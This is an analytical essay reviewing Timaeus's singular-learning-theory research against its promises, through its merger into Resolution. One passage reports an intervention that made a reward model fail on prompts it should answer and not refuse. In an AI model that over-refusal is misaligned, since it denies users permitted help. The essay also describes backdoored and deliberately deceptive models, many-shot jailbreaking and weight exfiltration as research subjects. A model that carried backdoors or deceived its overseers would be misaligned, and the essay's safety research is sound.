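GPT2-small is the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In its July 2024 funding proposal, Timaeus described "more limited experience" with models of that size than with models in the millions of parameters. It foresaw no fundamental obstacle to scaling up another tenfold, but warned that researchers would have to spend time on tuning and basic checks at each new scale. The review of 2024 describes no analysis of GPT-2, so the GPT-2 target seems to have lapsed. The team moved on to Pythia, which is much better suited to studying development because copies of the model were saved during training.

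In February 2025, Timaeus made the much bolder claim that it had scaled its main techniques to billions of parameters, "eliminating our main concerns around tractability". It named no model and cited no paper to support this. In the papers it did list, the 100-million-parameter networks were linear and the language models were small transformers. Outsiders had to take the claim on trust until October 2025, when Urdshals and colleagues published LLC estimates for models with billions of parameters. Their paper makes the claim credible, at least for the LLC of a whole model, but Timaeus should have said in February that it was reporting unpublished work.

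Timaeus acknowledged that its results did not show whether the techniques would work on frontier models with hundreds of billions of parameters. For 2025 it promised to apply them to models with tens of billions, which it expected to be enough to study leading systems because small reasoning models were improving quickly. The largest model in its published work had 6.9 billion parameters that year and 9 billion by September 2026.

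### The hiring posts as roadmaps

In July 2024, between progress reports, Timaeus advertised for two research assistants to help study language models of 1 to 10 billion parameters and measure how easily further training could undo a model's safety training.

In January 2025, Timaeus advertised for a research engineer who would work towards models with "O(100B)" parameters, meaning on the order of 100 billion. The same line appeared in its adverts for engineers that September and in January and April 2026. It described a duty of the job and had no deadline, so it was not a promise like the 2025 target. Over those 15 months, the largest model in a published measurement remained well below a tenth of that size.

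The research areas changed more than the scale did. Both 2025 posts listed the developmental interpretability of language models, near-term safety applications, and theory, in the same words. In January 2026, Timaeus replaced these with two programmes:

- spectroscopy, on models of up to 20 billion parameters;
- patterning, which uses susceptibilities to choose training data that will produce or prevent particular structures in a model.

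The phrase "developmental interpretability", the name of the original agenda, appears in neither of the 2026 posts. A footnote to the 2024 review had called the developmental perspective central but had already added that researchers could also use SLT to interpret models without studying their development. By 2026, Timaeus was putting its main effort into probing trained models and reshaping their training data, and much less into watching for transitions during training.

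In February 2025, Timaeus wrote that it had overcome the key engineering hurdles. In April 2026, it advertised for a specialist in sampling, which it called the "computational backbone of everything we do", to diagnose whether samplers had converged and to design more efficient ones. This suggests that Timaeus had a workable method by February 2025, but that making it reliable on large models was still a research problem in April 2026.

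Timaeus's staff and funding grew over this period. It started with four people and about $145,000. By July 2024 it had the equivalent of 6.5 full-time staff and had raised $800,000 since its launch. In February 2025 it had eight people and around $2.5 million for that year, and by April 2026 it had about 20 people, working mainly from Berkeley, Melbourne and London. But the jobs it advertised in January 2026 were hourly contracts tied to grants of six months to a year, and it could not commit to keeping people on until it had confirmed more funding.

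### Do the measurements validate the theory?

Ji, Wang and Sun, at the University of California, Los Angeles, independently tested the methods on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They first intervened on the model's components and watched its predictions to identify a circuit that helps it choose the right closing bracket. Then they measured the loss landscape around each of the model's 144 components at 154 points in training, to see whether the geometry changed when a component's role did.

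Ji and colleagues found that the usual sampler, with standard settings for the pull, moved each weight by several times the weight's own size, far enough to change the model's predictions. A pull strong enough to prevent this determined the result, so they learned almost nothing about the model. They therefore confined their draws to a region where the predictions stayed the same. Within it, changes in curvature tracked changes in a component's importance, with a median rank correlation of 0.51 after adjustment for other factors. But most of this correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, so it is weaker evidence of when a particular component takes on its role.

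This moderately supports the idea that a network's geometry reflects its computation. It is also a reason for caution about LLC estimates at this scale, because a sampler that leaves the solution it is meant to describe no longer measures that solution. The test covered one model and one task, which the model performs only moderately well. Ji and colleagues also point out that curvature is already a standard measure of how much a parameter matters. To show that SLT adds something, researchers have to separate its contribution from that of curvature, which earlier studies at this scale had not done.

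Dmitry Vaintrob, a former mathematician, objects to how Timaeus interprets its successes. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, he praises the experiments, including the work of Baker and colleagues on susceptibilities, but argues that none of them is properly a result of SLT. The experiments measure quantities such as free energy and susceptibility, which physicists define for all sorts of systems. SLT's more specific claim is that the degenerate points of the loss landscape determine the values of these quantities, and an experiment can find a useful signal without testing that claim.

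He doubts the claim mainly because SLT's formulas require exact degeneracy. If a direction that looks flat curves even very slightly, then with unlimited data the model behaves like a regular one. Real networks approximate their tasks, so he expects exact degeneracy to be rare, apart from what is built into the architecture.

One of Vaintrob's examples is approximating a matrix from a neural network by a product of two smaller ones. The matrix's singular values, which measure the strength of its independent components, typically shrink gradually without reaching zero. Applying SLT requires treating the small ones as exactly zero. Vaintrob reports that the resulting formula is wrong even about how fast free energy grows with the amount of data, although he leaves out much of the derivation. His other example is a network that learns modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A different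 theory correctly predicts this network's free energy, but the coefficient it gives is irrational, whereas SLT requires learning coefficients to be rational.

Vaintrob's argument doesn't undermine the measurements, but it weakens the claim in *Timaeus in 2024* that the year's papers had validated SLT within the science of deep learning. Finding stages in training, or heads that specialise, shows that the instruments detect something real, but neither finding requires exact degeneracy. The best quantitative evidence for the estimator comes from Furman and Lau's deep linear networks. The researchers chose the true parameters themselves, so each network could represent its target perfectly, which Vaintrob argues networks can't do on realistic tasks.

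Timaeus did not reply beneath the post. In a talk that was not a response to Vaintrob, Hoogland conceded part of the argument. He qualified the claim that SLT "solves" the problem of generalising to data like the training data, because the result depends on conditions about very large samples. He also acknowledged that modelling SGD as Bayesian learning leaves a gap. He defended the approach on practical grounds, saying that researchers derive predictions in the idealised setting and then check whether they hold in real networks. That is a reasonable way to develop instruments, but it doesn't answer Vaintrob's question of whether degeneracy is the reason they work.

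## Which of the promised safety applications were delivered?

In July 2024, Timaeus asked donors on Manifund for $670,000 to fund eight months of work on "immediate, real-world safety concerns". It considered its original research idea proven and the LLC ready for use on models with billions of parameters.

Two of the projects Timaeus proposed concerned backdoors, hidden behaviours that a model shows only in response to a trigger. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had found that training a model against its backdoor could make the backdoor more specific instead of removing it, and they suspected this was because SGD prefers the simpler modification. Timaeus planned to investigate this using the free energy formula and refined LLCs. It also hoped to detect backdoors directly by measuring refined LLCs on two sets of inputs that look almost alike. A model with a backdoor may compute its answers differently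 on the two sets, and the LLCs might reveal the difference.

Another project was about many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a long prompt with examples of bad behaviour until the model imitates them. Finally, Timaeus promised to demonstrate a minimal understanding-based evaluation on models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive or given backdoors. Besides these four projects, it had just started a study with the Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit, of how easily further training could reverse the safety training of models with about 7 billion parameters.

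Timaeus received $80,680, about 12% of what it had asked for. The table compares its plans with the close-out it posted in August 2026.

| Project | Planned submission | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Many-shot jailbreaking | January or February 2025 | Not done |
| Reversibility of safety training | January or February 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Simplicity biases and deceptive alignment | May 2025 | Became a position paper, then patterning |
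| Backdoor detection | May 2025 | No detector built |
| Minimal understanding-based evaluation | September 2025 | Became "singular psychometrics", never published |

The reversibility study is missing because Timaeus reported only on the "four proposed projects". Timaeus still listed reversibility among its research areas when it advertised for staff in 2025, so it doesn't seem to have dropped the idea early. In place of the jailbreaking project, Timaeus pointed to a related paper, *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), in which Baker, Pathak and colleagues search for prompts that produce a chosen behaviour in small transformers trained on artificial sequences.

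### Money, priorities and competition

Timaeus gave the funding shortfall and changed priorities as its general reasons. The shortfall mattered at first. In an early 2025 update, the team said it had gone straight to the evaluation project because the proposal was not fully funded and other research had opened up new possibilities.

Lack of funding is a weaker explanation for what happened later. According to Manifund, Timaeus received two grants in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million, from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. That is more than five times the sum Timaeus had sought for these projects, although the donor may have intended it for other work. The jailbreaking project also had partial funding when Timaeus proposed it, but the team didn't do it. From 2025 onwards, the main reason must have been that Timaeus preferred to work on other things, chiefly susceptibilities.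 This was probably a good scientific decision, but the close-out covers it in only half a sentence.

For two of the projects, Timaeus added that other people had pursued similar ideas first. One was singular psychometrics, which was meant to test whether the LLC could distinguish a model that has memorised a benchmark from one that has learned the underlying skill. Timaeus explained that other researchers had independently taken up some of the project's key ideas, such as using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates both the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the people answering them. That makes a paper less novel, but it doesn't answer the question about the LLC, on which Timaeus reported no result, positive or negative, in the close-out.

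Timaeus gave a better explanation for backdoors. It wrote that someone else had detected them using the Bayesian influence function, which estimates how individual training examples affect a model and is closely related to the refined LLC. Hoogland had co-written a 2025 paper on this function, so Timaeus can claim some indirect credit. The close-out doesn't name the person who detected the backdoors, so the result is hard to check.

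### The deadlines set in February 2025

In its review of 2024, Timaeus wrote that until recently it had been unable to apply its research directly to safety, because it first had to verify the science and scale up the techniques. Only seven months earlier, it had told donors it was ready to start. The review set new deadlines, the first of which was to complete initial projects on psychometrics and weight exfiltration by April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Timaeus also hoped to show within six to twelve months, or by February 2026 at the latest, that its methods could make the leading models of the day safer.

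Timaeus said on Manifund that it expected to finish the psychometrics project by the end of March and share a final update in April 2025. It missed these deadlines. It posted the update 16 months late and confirmed that there would be no paper. By February 2026, the closest thing to a safety improvement it had published was a set of experiments on very small transformers.

Weight exfiltration means stealing a model by copying its parameters, which is easier if the thief can compress them into a smaller file. In its exfiltration project, Timaeus wanted to use SLT to find the theoretical limits of compression and then analyse what they imply for security. The first half of this plan matches *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which Urdshals and colleagues published in October 2025 with funding from the institute.

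Their theory concerns two-part codes, in which a sender first transmits a description of a model and then uses the model to encode the data. They prove that there is a code whose extra length, compared with one based on the true distribution of the data, is approximately

λ log n

where λ is the learning coefficient and n the number of samples. For a regular model with d parameters this gives the classical answer, (d/2) log n. To connect the result to ordinary compression, they estimate how precisely a computer must store each weight to keep the rise in loss below ε:

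bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε)

To leading order, halving λ therefore halves the number of bits. This second step is less formal. It compares the volume of one cell of the storage grid with the volume of the low-loss region around the solution, but a small cell can stick out of a region that is long and thin.

Urdshals and colleagues found the linear relationship between compressibility and the estimated LLC in Pythia models by rounding the weights to coarser and coarser grids until the loss had risen by 0.5. Their linear fits to this critical grid size had an R² of at least 0.98, but they left out some checkpoints. Both quantities also tend to rise during training, and plotting the critical grid size against the training step gives similar-looking curves. The high R² therefore doesn't establish that the LLC determines compressibility. Other compression methods gave less clear results.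 When they split the weight matrices into smaller factors, the largest model's compressibility levelled off late in training while its LLC kept rising. When they removed attention heads, the curves were too rugged for a comparison.

The project's work on security amounted to one paragraph in an appendix. Urdshals and colleagues wrote there that future work could provide robust bounds on the information needed to transmit a specific capability, which would help to calibrate security measures. Their theorem can't provide such bounds, because it guarantees only that a short description exists, and a defender needs to know that no shorter one does. They also point out that a large part of a model's capacity goes into memorised material that may be irrelevant to a particular capability. A thief who wanted only that capability might therefore need a much smaller file. Timaeus delivered a useful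 paper on compression six months late and did not deliver the analysis of exfiltration.

### Patterning and reward models

Timaeus's close-out credits the project on simplicity biases with two papers. The conceptual part became *You Are What You Eat*, the position paper on how data shape a model's structure. The applied work, according to the close-out, continued in a January 2026 paper "which targets reward-model biases". That description is inaccurate, because Wang and Murfet (2026) ran no experiments on reward models in *Patterning*, the January paper. They mention reward models only in an appendix on applications, all of which they call "prospective". There they hypothesise that reward models learn to favour long answers partly because "longer is better" is a simpler rule than a careful judgement of quality.

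What the paper does contain is a method for working backwards from a desired internal structure to the training data that would produce it. If χ is the matrix of a model's susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the measured quantities by dμ = χ dh. In patterning, researchers choose dμ and calculate

dh = χ† dμ

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ. For an achievable target, this gives the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect, to a first approximation.

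Wang and Murfet first tried this on the induction circuit of the 3-million-parameter language model. They identified the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit and retrained the model with those tokens at zero, one, two or four times their normal weight. At zero weight, induction heads hardly formed. At four times the weight, they formed earlier and more strongly, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. The direction of the effect was expected, because researchers already knew that repeated text produces induction heads. Measuring enough susceptibilities for the experiment took about 500 times as much compute as training the model.

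The other main experiment is more relevant to alignment because it reproduces, on a small scale, the problem that two models can pass the same tests and behave differently elsewhere. Small transformers had to judge whether a string of brackets was correctly nested. The training data left out every incorrectly nested string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a model could score perfectly either by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets. The two rules give different answers only on the omitted strings, so those strings are needed to tell which rule a model learned.

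Wang and Murfet looked for training strings that affected the LLC of one solution more than the other. They found two recognisable types, added more of each type to a separate copy of the data, and trained 100 new models on each copy. On the original data, the models were right about the omitted strings 31% of the time on average. Adding strings that were nested except for two extra closing brackets cut the average to 0.4%, and all 100 models learned to count. Adding strings with nearly equal numbers of brackets raised the average to 49.7%. In both cases, the training data contained no examples on which the two rules disagree.

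That is considerable control, but only the first intervention worked as the theory predicted, by raising the LLC of the nesting solution. Wang and Murfet designed the second to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but it lowered the LLC of both solutions, the nesting solution's more. They suggest that the changes in the data may have been too large for a first-order approximation.

Wang and colleagues published the reward-model result in *Patterning in Practice* in September 2026, after the merger and the close-out. Many reward models give higher scores to long answers with headings and lists. This bias starts in the data, and training exaggerates it. In the open datasets that earlier researchers had examined, people chose the longer answer 56 to 63% of the time. RM-Bench, the benchmark used in the paper, tests for the bias by pairing right and wrong answers written in different styles.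 The right answer is longer or more elaborately formatted in Easy pairs, the styles match in Normal pairs, and the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted in Hard pairs.

Wang and colleagues aimed for a model that would do worse on the Easy pairs and better on the Hard ones. They calculated a weight for every pair of answers in the training data, then retrained the 9-billion-parameter model. One version used the losses on the three difficulty levels as targets. Another also split these losses by subject, giving fifteen targets. The scores below are percentages of pairs judged correctly, averaged over five runs. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark they used as a check.

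| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The original model scored below chance on the Hard pairs. The first reweighting raised its score there by 14.2 points but lowered its score on the Easy pairs by 14. Some of that loss would be expected from a model that has stopped relying on style. The largest published gain from a comparable method is SteerRM's 13.2 points, but that was on a different reward model, so the two figures don't show which method is better. The targets also came from the same benchmark as the headline score, and both reweighted versions scored lower on RewardBench 2.

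The intervention also caused the model's performance to collapse on one safety category of RM-Bench, made up of prompts that a model should answer and not refuse. Because patterning gives every training pair its own weight, Wang and colleagues could trace most of the damage to a small class of pairs. They confirmed this with an ablation and used the diagnosis to design the fifteen-target version. The same pair weights also worked, without recalculation, on Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly on a Llama model. Reusing the weights saves computation, and the result suggests that they reflect properties of the data as well as of one model.

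This is the best practical result to come out of the agenda so far. It doesn't fulfil the February 2025 promise, because it arrived seven months after the latest promised date and used an open model well behind the frontier. Wang and colleagues describe style biases as relatively trivial, and useful mainly for testing whether developers can direct a model's behaviour at all. But in the same 2025 review, Timaeus had said its research might lead to, for example, new ways of curating data for training on human preferences in two or more years, and a first version took 19 months.

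### Two outside judgements from 2024

Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR AI, commented on the second Manifund proposal while it was raising money. He was impressed by Timaeus's team and by how well it had executed its plans, but he had not evaluated the research in depth and asked people not to defer to him on it. He was somewhat sceptical of the whole approach because he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks turn out to explain little. If SLT proved a dead end, he expected Timaeus to recognise this and move on to something valuable.

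Gleave disclosed two small conflicts of interest. He informally advised Timaeus about once a month, and FAR AI, which ran the office Hoogland worked from, might earn a little more if Timaeus grew. These ties are some reason to discount his praise, though he probably also knew the team better than most donors. His expectation has proved reasonably accurate. Timaeus never called SLT a dead end, but it moved from watching for transitions to reshaping training data.

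The same month, a sceptic set a more demanding test in the comments on Järviniemi's *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory* (2024). The sceptic, who admitted to knowing little about the subject, accepted that Timaeus's experiments gave SLT some grounding in reality but saw no evidence that it was useful. For instance, the sceptic argued, one could simply test what the small transformers could do at each point in training. A researcher working on the agenda replied that the experiments were meant to validate the theory, and conceded that "the pudding has yet to arrive". When he asked what would change the sceptic's mind, the sceptic said it would take interesting predictions in some case, or a notable improvement in people's ability to predict how models behave, even if only for some kinds of behaviour.

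The researcher offered one prediction, which he had already made in 2023, that there would be stages in which the loss stays fairly constant while the LLC falls. Timaeus found such stages, but its team wrote in 2025 that no existing theory explained them. The researcher also said that a Manifund page would soon present projects on safety fine-tuning and deceptive alignment. Those projects were the most likely to meet the test, but the experiments Timaeus proposed for them did not lead to published results.

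The reward-model paper partly meets the sceptic's standard. Susceptibilities predicted which training pairs to reweight, and the retrained model changed in the intended direction. They did not predict the collapse in the safety category, which the team explained only afterwards. Susceptibilities are also closely related to influence functions, an older tool for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, so it isn't clear how much of the success is due to SLT. The sceptic could fairly count this as an interesting prediction in one case, but not yet as a notable improvement in predicting behaviour.

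### The merger into Resolution

In June 2026, Timaeus joined members of the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team to form Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, heads the research, and the founders plan to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. The institute had already funded the compressibility paper and employed one of its two lead authors, and Irving and another Resolution founder had given feedback on it. The merger is a strong endorsement of Timaeus's work by people who knew it well, but it isn't independent because they had been involved in that work.

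In July, Resolution announced a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, its only funder at the start. The base amount is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Manifund used the news to argue for early donations. It attributed a fifth of the grant to Timaeus and calculated that the money donated in 2023 had "returned" 53 times its value. Manifund has an interest in that conclusion, and the calculation measures later fundraising, not research results.

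SLT is one of several approaches the grant supports. In its launch post, Resolution wrote that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. This must include Timaeus, which had hoped in 2023 to produce concrete new alignment techniques within two years. The founders added that SLT might provide "the knobs" (when to intervene in training to influence a model's behaviour) but not the settings (what that behaviour should be). They hope to get the settings from scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily judge, such as having two systems debate each other.

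In the reward-model experiment, too, other researchers had already identified the bias towards long, formatted answers and built the benchmark that reveals it. Wang and colleagues chose the direction of the change and used susceptibilities to work out how much weight to give each training pair.
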